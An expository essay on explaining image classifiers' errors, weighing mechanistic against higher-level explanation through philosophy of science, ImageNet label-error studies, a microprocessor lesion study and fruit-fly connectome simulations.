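# What Counts as Explaining a Neural Network's Classification Errors: Mechanistic and Higher-Level Explanation

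## What an explanation of a classification error has to do

An image classifier is a computer program that takes a photograph and returns one label from a fixed list, such as *cow*, *camel* or *boat*. Most image classifiers are neural networks, which compute the label through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. A classification error occurs when the network returns the wrong label. Engineers want to know why these errors happen so that they can prevent future ones, and doctors, regulators and the people affected have their own reasons to ask. What counts as an answer is partly a philosophical question, which philosophers of science were debating long before there were neural networks to explain.

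Suppose a network classifies a photograph of a cow on a beach as a camel, and somebody asks why. One answer is a trace of every arithmetic step the network performed on that photograph, ending in a higher score for *camel* than for *cow*. Another, one sentence long, is that the network had learned to rely on the background, because nearly all the camels in its training photographs stood on sand and nearly all the cows on grass.

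A complete printout of the network's calculations is correct but nearly useless to someone asking why it misclassified a photograph of a cow on a beach. The printout does not separate the few numbers that mattered from the millions that did not, and it contains nothing about any other photograph. The one-sentence explanation, that the cow was on sand, implies that the network may misclassify other cows on beaches but is less likely to misclassify cows in meadows. It also suggests training the network on more photographs of cows on beaches. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed research on how people explain things to one another and concluded that they hardly ever expect the whole cause of an event and instead select one or two causes from many. But unlike the printout, the short explanation may be false, since the network may have reacted to the cow's tan coat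 and not to the sand at all.

### How a classifier reaches an answer

A photograph enters the network as a grid of numbers recording the brightness of each colour at each point. The first layer multiplies these by other numbers, called weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple fixed operation to each sum, such as replacing negative sums with zero. The results are the layer's activations for that photograph. The next layer repeats the procedure on these activations with its own weights, and so on, often through dozens of layers. The last layer produces one score, called a logit, for each label. The label with the highest logit is the network's answer.

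Engineers usually set a network's weights by supervised learning, which Räz (2024) describes in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*. They start with a dataset of inputs paired with correct labels and split it into a training set and a test set. On the training set, an optimisation procedure adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a measure of how far the network's answers are from the given labels. The engineers then use the test set, which played no part in training, to check whether the network generalises, meaning that it also gets new examples right. After that, the weights stay fixed, and only the activations change from one photograph to the next.

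This procedure will use any cue that goes with the right label in the training data, even if the cue doesn't go with that label elsewhere. A cue that fails elsewhere is called a shortcut. If the short reply about the cow is true, sand is a shortcut. A network that relies on sand can still score well on the test set, because test images from the same source as the training images will also show camels on sand.

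The last step for the beach photograph is easy to do by hand if one pretends that only two activations reach the final layer. Let one of them, *sand*, grow with the amount of sand in the picture, and the other, *shape*, with how cow-like the animal's outline is. For this photograph *sand* is 3 and *shape* is 2. With some made-up weights, the logits are:

camel = (1.5 × sand) + (0.2 × shape) = 4.9

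cow = (−0.5 × sand) + (2 × shape) = 2.5

So the network answers *camel*. Each of the two activations stands for a feature, a property of the input that the network represents. In real networks, a feature usually corresponds to a direction in the activations, which is a pattern across many of them, rather than to a single activation. Researchers call a feature a concept when people can name it. A circuit is a subset of the network's parts and connections that carries out an identifiable piece of the computation, such as the parts that turn a grainy yellow texture into a high value for *sand*. Researchers often study what a part does by ablation, which means switching it off and seeing what changes. Setting *sand* to 0 leaves *camel* with 0.4 and *cow* with 4, so the network now classifies the cow correctly.

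### The levels at which one can explain an error

The same mistake allows replies at several levels of description, and each directs attention to something different that people could alter.

| Level | Reply to "why *camel*?" | What one could alter |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | These products and sums gave 4.9 for *camel* and 2.5 for *cow* | Individual weights |
| Features and circuits | A strong *sand* activation raised the *camel* logit and lowered the *cow* logit | The activation, or the connections that carry it |
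| Training data | Camels stood on sand and cows on grass | The mix of training photographs |
| Task and labels | The task was to match labels, and matching them never required attention to the animal | The task, the list of labels, or a label that is itself wrong |

A mechanistic explanation describes what the network's internal parts do and how they connect. A full trace of the network's computation is not enough, because it lists the steps without identifying what any part does. A higher-level explanation leaves out the internal parts and is based on the training data, the task, the labels or a pattern across many errors.

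Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, adopts a similar division from the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses and the physical material that carries out the procedure. Yao argues that explanations at one level do not replace those at another. We can explain how a program works without describing the electrons in the processor, even though their movement carries out the program. Other philosophers hold that the mechanistic level has priority.

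### Five accounts of explanation

The modern debate starts with *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948), which treats an explanation as a deduction. Its first example is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The column drops for a moment and then rises. The glass warms and expands first, which makes more room for the mercury. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands more than glass does. The drop and the rise follow from the laws of thermal expansion and the facts about this thermometer. Hempel and Oppenheim required that the event follow logically from the premises, and that the premises be true, be testable by experience, and include general laws that the deduction needs. Explanation and prediction have the same form on this account, so anyone who had a fully adequate explanation before the event could have predicted it.

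By that standard, the printout is a much better explanation than the sentence about the background. The logits follow strictly from the weights and the pixels, if we accept the network's fixed rule from inputs to outputs as a sort of law. *What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) argues that this account and three others apply to neural networks as they do to any other phenomenon, and that added complexity makes an explanation harder to understand but no less an explanation. "It relied on the background" looks more like an example Hempel and Oppenheim gave of an incomplete explanation, that a car overturned because a tyre blew out. That explanation is incomplete because the accident can't be derived from the blowout alone.

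That verdict is hard to accept, and two of the counterexamples that Woodward collects in *Explanation* help to show what has gone wrong. We can deduce a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow, the angle of the sun and the laws of optics, but the shadow doesn't explain the height. We can also validly deduce that Mr Jones fails to get pregnant from the fact that he takes birth control pills and the true generalisation that all men who take them fail to get pregnant, but this doesn't explain why he fails to get pregnant. Like the pills, many of the multiplications in a full trace enter into the deduction but make no difference to the answer.

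Woodward proposes that explanations give information about what would have happened otherwise. Had Mr Jones stopped taking the pills, nothing would have changed. Woodward (2000) describes explanatory relationships as ones that people could in principle use for manipulation and control, because they show how one variable would change if somebody changed another. His example of a gas closely resembles the case of the printout. The gas expands into a larger container and settles at a new pressure. Nobody can follow each of its roughly 6 × 10²³ molecules, but even a complete record of their paths would not explain the pressure, because it would leave out the conditions under which the pressure would have been the same and those under which it would have been different. Nearly every other arrangement of molecules with the same initial temperature, pressure and volume would have led to the same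 final pressure.

In the case of the cow, a little algebra supplies this information. With *shape* at 2, the network outputs *camel* whenever *sand* is above 1.8 and *cow* whenever it is below. The weights already determine that threshold, but to find it one has to consider photographs other than the misclassified one.

For the philosopher Michael Strevens, explaining an event includes removing details that make no difference to it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, his method starts with all the physical influences on an event and a deduction of the event from them. It then removes every premise the deduction doesn't need and weakens the others as far as possible while the event still follows. The remaining factors are the difference-makers. In looser and more common usage, a difference-maker is any factor that would have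 changed the outcome if it had been different. If a rock breaks a window, its exact path affects how the glass shatters but not whether it does, so an explanation of why the window broke omits the exact path. Likewise, "*sand* was 3" becomes the weaker "*sand* was above 1.8".

Strevens also limits this weakening. A rock and a sonic boom can both break a window, but "a rock or a sonic boom" is no deeper an explanation than "a rock", because the two processes are too physically different. Similarly, "sand, or a tan coat, or a hump-shaped dune behind the animal" might cover every cow that a network misclassified as a camel, but it would still be three separate explanations.

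Biologists seldom have laws to deduce from, and they usually look for a mechanism instead. *Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver 2000) defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting state to a final one. A description of a mechanism is only a sketch until it covers every step from start to finish. It also needs more than one level, because understanding what a sodium channel in a nerve cell does requires knowing its part in the nerve impulse. For the cow on the beach, a complete description would identify the parts of the network that respond to sand and follow their effect, step by step, to the *camel* logit. "It relied on the background" is at most a sketch. Philosophers disagree about how much detail a good explanation needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports Craver's view that a celebrated model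 of the nerve impulse remained a sketch because it left out how the channels open and close at the molecular level. It also reports the reply of several critics that leaving out detail can make an explanation better.

Machamer and colleagues also warn that an explanation can make a phenomenon intelligible and still be wrong. In 1954 the biologist James Watson suggested that RNA has holes of different shapes, and that different amino acids fit into them and so line up in the right order to form a protein. But the RNA in ribosomes, where cells assemble proteins, turned out to be much the same in species whose DNA differed greatly, so it could hardly have the different holes that different proteins would need. A tidy diagram of a circuit in a neural network can mislead in the same way. Researchers use the word "faithfulness" for how closely an explanation matches what the network actually computes.

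All this assumes that the question is clear, but often it isn't. Van Fraassen (1980), in *Empiricism and Scientific Methodology* and the chapter after it, asks why Adam ate the apple. Somebody may want to know why he ate it rather than another fruit, or rather than hand it back to Eve. "He was hungry" answers only the second question. Contrastive questions like these have the form "why this rather than that?", though in conversation people usually leave the "rather than" unsaid. The sand explains why the network answered *camel* rather than *cow*. It does little to explain why the network answered *camel* rather than *boat*, since boats lie on beaches too, and a better explanation would mention the four legs. Räz points out that the contrast can also lie in the model or the data, as when we ask why this network made the mistake when another network, or the same one trained on different photographs,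 did not.

Van Fraassen borrows an example from the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson, a fatal road accident. The physician cites a haemorrhage, the barrister the driver's negligence, the carriage-builder a faulty brake, and the town planner the tall shrubbery at the corner. Van Fraassen argues that these causes can't simply be added up, because the planner holds the car fixed and imagines a different corner, while the carriage-builder holds the corner fixed and imagines better brakes. Similarly, one engineer may keep the network and change the photograph, while another keeps the photograph and changes the training data. Van Fraassen concludes that even an omniscient being, with all the information needed to answer any why-question, would not thereby have an explanation, because information becomes an explanation only in relation to a question. The same applies to the information in the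 printout.

Specifying a contrast still leaves open what makes an answer favour one alternative over the others. Van Fraassen considers Bengt Hansson's proposal that a good answer makes the actual outcome more probable than the alternatives are on average, and finds that it allows bad answers. Most people who take vitamin C get over their colds, so on this proposal the vitamin would explain the recovery even if it had no effect. Something like Woodward's test is still needed to rule out that answer.

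### One error, a kind of error, an error rate

The question "Why did the network get it wrong?" may be about one photograph, a kind of mistake, or how often mistakes happen. Van Fraassen holds that people only explain an event as an event of some kind. In his view, they can explain why a uranium atom decayed, as a case of uranium decaying, but not why it decayed at that moment. Hempel and Oppenheim distinguished explaining a particular event from explaining a regularity. In their account, one explains a regularity by deducing it from a wider one, as physicists deduce Galileo's law of falling bodies from Newton's laws. Räz recommends stating which part of machine learning one wants to explain and which part one uses to explain it.

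An invented example shows how much an explanation can depend on whether it is for a kind of error, an error rate or a single error. Suppose a test set has 1,000 photographs of cows, 50 of them on sand, and the network gets 40 of those 50 wrong and 19 of the other 950. Its reliance on background may well explain why it labels cows on sand *camel*. Explaining its 5.9 per cent error rate for cows also requires knowing how few of the cows in the test set stand on sand. If half of them did, and the network erred as often as before on each sort of picture, the rate would rise to 41 per cent with every weight unchanged. Sand explains none of the 19 errors on cows photographed elsewhere. Nor does it fully explain any single error on a cow that stood on sand, because the network classified ten such cows correctly. A full explanation would have to add what set the other 40 apart, perhaps a less cow-like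 outline.

### Four tests

Together these accounts suggest four tests to put to any proposed explanation of an error.

1. Does it answer the contrast that the questioner had in mind?
2. Does it predict further errors?
3. Does it say what change would have prevented this one?
4. Does the repair that it suggests work?

The contrast test comes from van Fraassen, and even a completely true explanation can fail it. Hempel and Oppenheim tied explanation to prediction, but the second test requires more than deriving the error that is already known. The background explanation implies that the network will mislabel many new photographs of cows on beaches and few of cows in meadows. One can check this by collecting such photographs and counting the errors. If the network labels most of the beach cows correctly, that counts against the explanation, however well it seemed to fit the first photograph.

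The third comes from Woodward's account. In the photograph, this means replacing the sand with grass, leaving the cow unchanged, and seeing whether the answer changes. The fourth is a separate test, because an intervention can pass one and fail the other. Ablating *sand* in the toy network corrects the error on the cow on the beach, but the altered network then classifies a camel in the desert, with *sand* at 3 and *shape* at 0.5, as a cow. The ablation changes the camel's logits from 4.6 for *camel* and −0.5 for *cow* to 0.1 and 1. The diagnosis was right about the first photograph, but the obvious repair moved the error to another. Retraining with cows on beaches and camels on grass might work better, but that would have to be tested.

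Philosophers dispute whether an explanation has to pass all four. According to *Explanation's Many Contrasts*, it is now commonly accepted that most or all explanations involve contrasts. Räz denies that all do, because a person can reasonably ask for an account of one output with no alternative in mind if the model is simple enough. Erasmus and colleagues go further, holding that something counts as an explanation if it corresponds to the world in the way that one of the standard accounts requires, whether or not anybody finds it satisfying. They would call the printout an explanation that people have trouble understanding. Whether or not it counts as an explanation, the printout on its own gives no guidance to someone who has to decide what to do about the cow.

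The repair test is the easiest to dispute. Woodward's "in principle" means that an explanation can be correct even if nobody can carry out the manipulation it describes, and a company may be unable to photograph ten thousand cows on beaches. A repair can also succeed for the wrong reason. If engineers add the beach photographs and the error goes away, the cause may have been the sand, or the network may have seen too few cows of a breed that the new photographs happened to include. To tell these apart, they would have to train another copy on photographs of the same number of extra cows of the same breed, all standing on grass.

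## ImageNet photographs counted as errors because the label was wrong

We know that *camel* was the wrong answer for the cow on the beach, but with real photographs we can't always be sure that an answer is wrong. Engineers count a network's errors by comparing its answers with a list of labels, so when a label is wrong, a correct answer counts as an error. Researchers have studied this problem most closely in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs from the web. Most use the 2012 version, which has 1,000 classes, over a million training images and 50,000 validation images. They usually test networks on the validation images because the labels of the official test set are not public.

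ImageNet's creators had workers check proposed labels for photographs without asking anyone to choose the best one. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) explains that they took the classes from WordNet, a database of English words arranged by meaning, and entered each class name into search engines. That name became the proposed label for the images found. Online workers then looked at a grid of results for, say, *canoe*, and picked out every image with a canoe in it. They were told to ignore other objects and did not know the other classes. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) describes some of the results. The validation photographs in the *canoe* class all show kayaks, the *tiger cat* class includes many tigers, and *laptop* and *notebook* are separate classes.

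### Reviewing the mistakes

By 2022, the best networks made so few apparent mistakes on ImageNet that people could review every one. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) did this for ViT-3B, then among the most accurate networks, in *When does dough become a bagel?* The five researchers served as the review panel. They used 20,000 validation images to which an earlier team had added other acceptable labels. Even with those labels counted as correct, ViT-3B appeared to get 676 images wrong.

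The panel removed 298 of the 676, or 44 per cent, from the list of mistakes. These included cases that the panel found unclear and photographs whose original label it judged faulty, so not all were clearly correct answers. In one photograph labelled *bee*, the network answered *fly*, and the insect was a bee-fly, which is a kind of fly. In another, the network classified a yellow car as a taxi, although only the colour suggested one. The reviewers identified the city from a bridge in the background, then confirmed the network's answer by finding pictures of that city's taxis with the same car model and number plate design.

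The panel sorted the other 378 into four categories.

| Category | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confusion of two similar classes | 64.0% | A wall clock classified as a sundial |
| An object with no class of its own, classified as something similar | 14.3% | A chinchilla classified as a hamster |
| Spurious correlation: the surroundings suggest an object that is absent | 13.8% | A desk with a monitor and mouse classified as a desktop computer |
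| An untypical member of its class | 7.9% | A stove classified as a hamper |

About 40 per cent of the 378 were mistakes that would be obvious to anyone who understood the classes, so correcting the labels still left many clear errors. The panel looked only at photographs where the network's answer differed from the accepted labels, so it would have missed any mistake that the network and the label shared. To decide what the class names meant, it relied more on the validation photographs than on dictionary definitions, which would seem to make *canoe* a correct answer for a kayak.

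A year earlier, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) had estimated in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* that an average of at least 3.3 per cent of labels were wrong across ten widely used test sets of images, text and sound. For ImageNet, an algorithm compared a network's confidence in each possible label with the label given, and flagged 5,440 suspicious photographs. Five online workers then looked at each one, and the original label counted as an error if fewer than three of them endorsed it. This happened for 2,916 photographs, or 5.83 per cent of the validation set. In 1,428 of these cases most of the workers preferred the label that the algorithm suggested, in 597 they saw both objects, in 293 they saw neither, and in 598 they reached no majority. The workers upheld the original label for the other 2,524 flagged photographs, so a network's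 outputs are rather weak evidence that a label is wrong.

Wrong labels can also hide errors, because a network that gives the same wrong answer as the label is scored as correct. On photographs whose wrong labels could be corrected, Northcutt and colleagues found that larger networks matched the original labels more often than smaller networks did, and the corrected labels less often. Presumably the training labels contain the same systematic mistakes, and the larger networks reproduce them better.

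Expert panels are slow, so Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, wrote a program to sort errors and ran it on 962 networks. Missing second labels accounted for up to 60 per cent of a network's errors under the usual one-label scoring. Of the 378 mistakes that the panel had sorted, the program left 62 unexplained and matched the panel's category for 73.1 per cent of the rest. But it matched only 7 of the 52 that the panel had attributed to spurious correlation, the category closest to the cow on the beach. The program assigns an error to that category when the network's answer and a correct label often occur together in other photographs, as skis and ski masks do. This co-occurrence makes it plausible that the surroundings caused the answer, but neither the program nor the panel tested this by changing the surroundings.

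### Relabelling the photographs

For the more recent *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), seven trained annotators relabelled all 50,000 validation images. They found that about 12 per cent of the original labels were wrong, including those of the 3.8 per cent of photographs that show nothing on ImageNet's list. A third of the photographs show objects from more than one class, compared with 11 to 22 per cent in earlier studies. This share depends heavily on which objects are counted. The annotators began by labelling every visible object, but the result varied with how hard each of them looked, so they switched to objects that a person notices at first sight.

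Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, used the new labels to examine the 1,892 photographs that 66 classifiers all get wrong. Of those for which the annotators had reached a decision, 61 per cent have a wrong label, and another 26 per cent have a correct label but show several objects from the list. Only 11 per cent show a single, correctly labelled object that none of the classifiers identified. Wrong labels are less common among the photographs that one ordinary classifier gets wrong, at 28 per cent. So when every network fails on the same photograph, it makes sense to check the label first.

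The new labels are also open to dispute. Guo compared them with an earlier relabelling and found that the two agree on whether the original label is right for only 86 per cent of the photographs. Among the photographs counted as errors for all 66 classifiers, the original label is wrong for 69 per cent according to the earlier relabelling and 61 per cent according to the new one.

The choice of labels can change which answers count as errors even when it hardly changes how many there are. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) scored the same answers against the old labels and against new ones for 625 of the classes. EVA-02, the most accurate classifier they tested, got 90.13 per cent right by the old labels and 90.04 per cent by the new, but only 84.37 per cent right by both. The new labels therefore changed whether its answer counted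 as right for about one photograph in nine. Part of this change comes from a scoring rule that accepts any answer for the 4.3 per cent of these photographs that show nothing on the list of classes.

### One photograph, three diagnoses

Peychev and colleagues reproduce a photograph that ImageNet labels *ox* but that also shows a barn. Suppose a network gives *barn* a logit of 5.0, *ox* 4.4 and every other label less. The network answers *barn*, which is an error according to ImageNet's label. The fitting diagnosis is "two right answers", because the photograph shows both objects and the scoring allows only one.

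Now suppose that ImageNet's label for the same photograph were *oxcart*, although there is no cart in it. The diagnosis becomes "wrong label". Yet the full trace does not change by a single digit, because the network never receives the label of a photograph it is classifying. (A wrong label in the training set is another matter, since it helps to set the weights and can cause errors of its own.)

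For a real confusion, suppose the label is again *ox*, but the building is a boathouse that looks exactly like a barn, with the water just outside the frame. The answer *barn* is now false, although the pixels and the trace are the same as before. Volkov and colleagues describe a similar case in ImageNet, a photograph of a snake labeled as a Saharan horned viper. That species looks nearly identical to the sidewinder to non-experts, and the annotators confirmed that this snake was a sidewinder by tracing the picture to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

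Most real confusions involve a visible difference, as when a network classifies a French horn as a cornet. The trace of that error has different numbers from the trace for the ox, but it is the same kind of record, and it doesn't contain the facts needed to tell the three diagnoses apart.

| Diagnosis | What makes it true | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | The labelled object is not in the photograph | The label |
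| Two right answers | The labelled object and the network's answer are both in the photograph | The scoring, so that it accepts either |
| Real confusion | The network's answer is not in the photograph | The network or its training data |

An answer is an error, then, only relative to a standard. The weights and the photograph determine the answer but not the standard, so nobody can establish from the weights alone that the answer is an error. Saul Kripke made a more general version of this argument. According to *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules* (2011), a chapter on his work, we can know that a machine has malfunctioned only if we assume which function it computes. Otherwise the apparent breakdown might be part of its normal operation. Feser (2012), in *Kripke contra computationalism*, gives the example of a machine that has always added correctly and then returns 5 for numbers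 larger than any it has handled before. It may have failed at addition or succeeded at "quaddition", an invented operation that gives 5 in such cases. Kripke concludes that no physical feature of the machine determines which. The point about ImageNet doesn't depend on this conclusion, since the standard there is a list of labels that people wrote and can revise.

Someone who wants to identify insects has good reason to reject agreement with ImageNet's labels as the standard for errors, because that standard counts *fly* as an error for the bee-fly. This is so even though training on those labels certainly affected the network's weights.

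### Does "the label was wrong" answer the question?

Someone who asks why the network answered *fly* may find the reply that the label was wrong unsatisfying, because it seems to answer a different question. The label played no part in the calculation, so it can't have caused the answer.

The objection is right about causes, but when a question rests on a false assumption, the proper response is to say so. Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, defines a presupposition of a question as anything that all its direct answers imply, and a corrective answer as the denial of a presupposition. "Did you wear the black hat yesterday or did you wear the white one?" presupposes that you wore one of them, and "neither" corrects it. Similarly, "Why did the network get the bee wrong?" presupposes that the network got it wrong, and "It was a fly" is a corrective answer.

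Two other questions remain after the label is corrected. The network's features or its training data would have to explain why it answered *fly* rather than *bee*, as they would for any correct answer. The way ImageNet's creators collected their labels explains why a correct answer counted as an error.

The first question can be worth asking even when there is no error to explain. Tsipras and colleagues asked people to pick out the main object in 2,156 photographs with several objects, and in 650 of them most people chose something other than ImageNet's label. Networks still gave ImageNet's label for these photographs far more often than they would have by picking one of the objects at random. For example, people tended to choose *military uniform* where ImageNet's label was *pickelhaube*, a spiked German helmet. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that networks use how common uniforms are in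 the *pickelhaube* photographs and how rare the helmets are in the *military uniform* ones. This would help a network match ImageNet's labels but might well lead to errors on other photographs.

Anyone diagnosing an error has to settle which of these questions to answer before looking for causes, because the repairs differ. If an engineer treats the bee-fly error as a real confusion and retrains the network until it answers *bee*, the network will get worse at recognising flies.

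## A microprocessor whose every wire could be recorded

Once engineers know that an error is the network's and not the label's, they can record every number the network computed in making it. Neuroscientists have long wanted the same access to brains. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) examined how much that access would help them by studying a computer chip as if it were a brain. Because people had designed the chip, Jonas and Kording could compare their results with how it actually worked.

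### The chip and its three games

The chip was the MOS 6502, which ran the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and an early Atari games console. An earlier team had removed its casing with acid, photographed the silicon and worked out the connections between its 3,510 transistors, which act as switches. Jonas and Kording used this wiring diagram to simulate the chip accurately enough to run the original games. They could record the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, about 1.5 gigabytes of data a second. They treated *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall* as three behaviours of an animal and simulated ten seconds of each, in which the chip started the game up but nobody played it.

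Most computer science students learn a good explanation of how such a chip works. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding the numbers in two registers (small stores inside the chip). An adder does the sum. It consists of logic gates, each made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether the usual methods of neuroscience would lead to this explanation.

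One of those methods is to damage part of a brain and see what the animal can no longer do. Jonas and Kording fixed each transistor "on", one at a time, and checked whether each game still drew its first frame.

| Effect of disabling one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

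(The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.) Jonas and Kording call the finding of "*Donkey Kong* transistors" among the 186 "grossly misleading". The transistors belong to parts such as adders, which do the same simple job in any game. Presumably a game still starts after a transistor is lost if starting up doesn't use that transistor. The program on the cartridge, not any individual transistor, determines whether the chip runs *Donkey Kong* or *Space Invaders*.

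Each individual result is true, in that the game would have started if the transistor had worked. But the results predict badly, because a finding about one game is unlikely to hold for others. Knowing that a part affected the outcome can therefore lead to a false account of what the part does. Ablation in a neural network has the same problem. If switching off a part corrects an error, the part mattered for that input, but its function may be quite different from producing that error.

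The other analyses were also misleading. Some transistors switched on more often at particular brightnesses of the latest pixel on the screen, much as some neurons respond to particular sights, but the five that Jonas and Kording show had no direct role in setting the brightness. Activity averaged over regions of the chip had rhythms like those of brain waves, but these were by-products of the computation. Jonas and Kording also inferred influence by testing whether past activity in one region helped to predict later activity in another. This test correctly showed that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of calculations, but for *Pitfall* it failed to show the accumulator's influence on the registers.

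Finally, Jonas and Kording compressed the activity of all the transistors into six patterns. Two of these followed the chip's clock, and a third followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These signals are real and important, but finding them revealed little about how the chip processes information. The recordings were already complete, so more data would not have helped.

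### Were the methods to blame?

Jonas and Kording largely agree with the objection that the methods were poor and that better ones would have found the adders. They suggest making the chip repeat a single operation, so that the effect of damaging a part would be easy to interpret, and looking for structures that a theory predicts, such as adders. They too expect a good explanation to be in terms of internal parts. The study is therefore evidence against the idea that recording all the small parts will reveal the larger ones, but not against mechanistic explanation.

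Better methods help. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, evolved a small neural network to play *Space Invaders*. It scored 337 points on average, against 148 for random moves. When they disabled one part at a time, the results were hard to reconcile. Cutting one neuron's connection to itself did more damage than any other cut, but disabling that whole neuron, with all eleven of its connections, did almost none.

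Fakhar and Hilgetag then disabled parts in many combinations and calculated each part's Shapley value, a measure from game theory. Suppose a network scores 100 if either neuron A or neuron B works and 0 if neither does. Disabling either one alone doesn't change the score, so a researcher testing one at a time would dismiss both. But if B is already disabled, disabling A lowers the score by 100. A's Shapley value is the average of the two cases, 50, and so is B's. In the *Space Invaders* network, the neuron with the loop now ranked first. The ranking still didn't show what that neuron did. Fakhar and Hilgetag had to study its workings to learn that, and they found that the most important connections let two neurons inhibit each other and themselves.

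Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, proposes testing the methods of systems neuroscience on artificial neural networks, which resemble brains more closely than chips do. Nobody knows in advance how a trained network works, so researchers can't steer a method towards the expected answer. They would judge the method by whether its hypotheses survive further experiments. Lindsay also concludes that recording technology was never the only bottleneck in neuroscience.

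### Rebuilding, explaining and simulating

The chip tests an old argument about reductionism, the view that the laws governing the parts of a thing account for the whole. In "More Is Different" (1972), the physicist Philip Anderson accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws, but denied that anyone could therefore reconstruct the world from them. New regularities appear at larger scales, and scientists need new concepts to describe them. Philosophers call such properties of a whole emergent.

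One of Anderson's examples is ammonia, whose pyramid-shaped molecule turns inside out about 30 billion times a second. Its average shape is therefore symmetrical, as a physicist would expect from the fundamental laws. A sugar molecule obeys the same laws but is far too large to flip this way, so it stays left-handed or right-handed. Chemists have to take that handedness into account, although the laws favour neither hand.

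Rebuilding a system's behavior from its parts is much easier for a chip or a neural network, so Anderson's difficulty hardly arises. A computer can simulate a chip's transistors to reproduce *Donkey Kong*, or use a network's weights to compute the label *camel*. People may still wonder why the chip or network produced that result.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam described such a case in "Philosophy and Our Mental Life" (1975). A board has a round hole one inch across and a square hole one inch high. A cubical peg with sides of 15/16 of an inch goes through the square hole but not the round one. In principle, a physicist could deduce this from the positions of every atom in the board and peg. Putnam thought that this deduction was either no explanation or a terrible one. The good explanation is that the board and peg are rigid, that the peg is narrower than the square hole, and that its diagonal,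 about 1.33 inches, is wider than the round hole. This explanation holds whether the board and peg are wood or steel, and it implies that a rigid peg with sides under about 0.71 inches would go through both holes.

The geometric explanation holds only if the materials are rigid. A peg made of soft wax might go through the round hole if pushed hard, and only facts about the material would explain why. A higher-level explanation can fail under conditions it doesn't mention, and people may need the lower level to identify those conditions.

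Climate scientists have the same problem in practice. Isaac Held argued in "The Gap between Simulation and Understanding in Climate Modeling" (2005) that simulating the climate well is different from understanding it. Comprehensive models include as many processes as their builders can manage, so they become nearly as hard to understand as the climate itself. Held recommended a hierarchy of models, from very simple to comprehensive, so that researchers could add one source of complexity at a time and see what changed. Biologists already have a similar hierarchy in bacteria, fruit flies and mice. A hierarchy is especially useful when the largest model is wrong. If that model puts too much rain over one ocean, running it again will repeat the error without showing which part to fix.

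### Simulations of the fruit fly

Some simulations built from low-level data have nevertheless made good predictions, and the clearest examples come from the fruit fly. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation built from the fly's connectome, a wiring diagram of more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Each simulated neuron adds up the signals it receives and fires when the total passes a threshold. All the neurons have the same electrical properties, and the researchers had only one number to adjust, which sets how strongly a single connection affects the next neuron.

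They used the simulation to predict which of 106 types of neuron would make a fly extend its proboscis, the tube it feeds through, and then activated the same types in living flies with light. Of the 11 types predicted to cause extension, 10 did, as did 4 of the 95 predicted not to. Because most types did not cause extension, predicting "no" every time would have been right for 92 of the 106. Across all their tests, 91 per cent of 164 predictions agreed with experiment, or 84 per cent when these 106 are excluded.

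At least one prediction contradicted biologists' belief that taste neurons known as Ir94e help attract flies to slightly salty food. In the simulation, these neurons inhibited feeding, though too weakly to stop a fly from responding to very strong sugar. Experiments confirmed both results. The simulation's behavior also depended on the wiring. Activating the sugar-sensing neurons always activated a motor neuron that lifts the proboscis when the connections were correct, but did so in only 1 of 100 simulations after the researchers shuffled the connection strengths.

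The simulation leaves out the shapes of neurons and many differences between them, so its successes suggest that these details make little difference to how a fly starts to feed. Other missing details do seem to matter, judging by where the simulation failed. It missed the effect of a neuron type called Phantom, probably because Phantom inhibits other neurons, which are already silent in the simulation. It also failed on a type called Usnea, which seems to rely on chemical messengers that the wiring diagram doesn't show.

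Shiu and colleagues also used the simulation to investigate why one signal fails. Certain touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae connect directly to a neuron that triggers grooming, but they barely activated it in either the simulation or recordings from living flies. Three other neurons appeared to block the signal, and silencing them in the simulation let it through. The researchers have not tested this in a living fly. If the result holds there, it will explain the failure in a way that a recording of all 125,000 neurons would not, because it shows what change lets the signal through.

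*Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* describes a simulation of another part of the fly, which combined the wiring with the requirement that the network detect motion. The simulation correctly predicted many responses of individual neurons, but it covers only one of the visual system's many functions.

Pugliese, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator for fly walking*, simulated the fly nerve cord, which controls the legs. In the simulation, they activated the neurons that carry commands down from the brain and found that one already known to trigger walking drove the strongest leg rhythm. They then pruned the network to three neurons that could still produce a rhythm, one inhibitory and two excitatory. This smaller circuit gave a short mechanistic explanation of how the simulated network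 can produce the rhythm.

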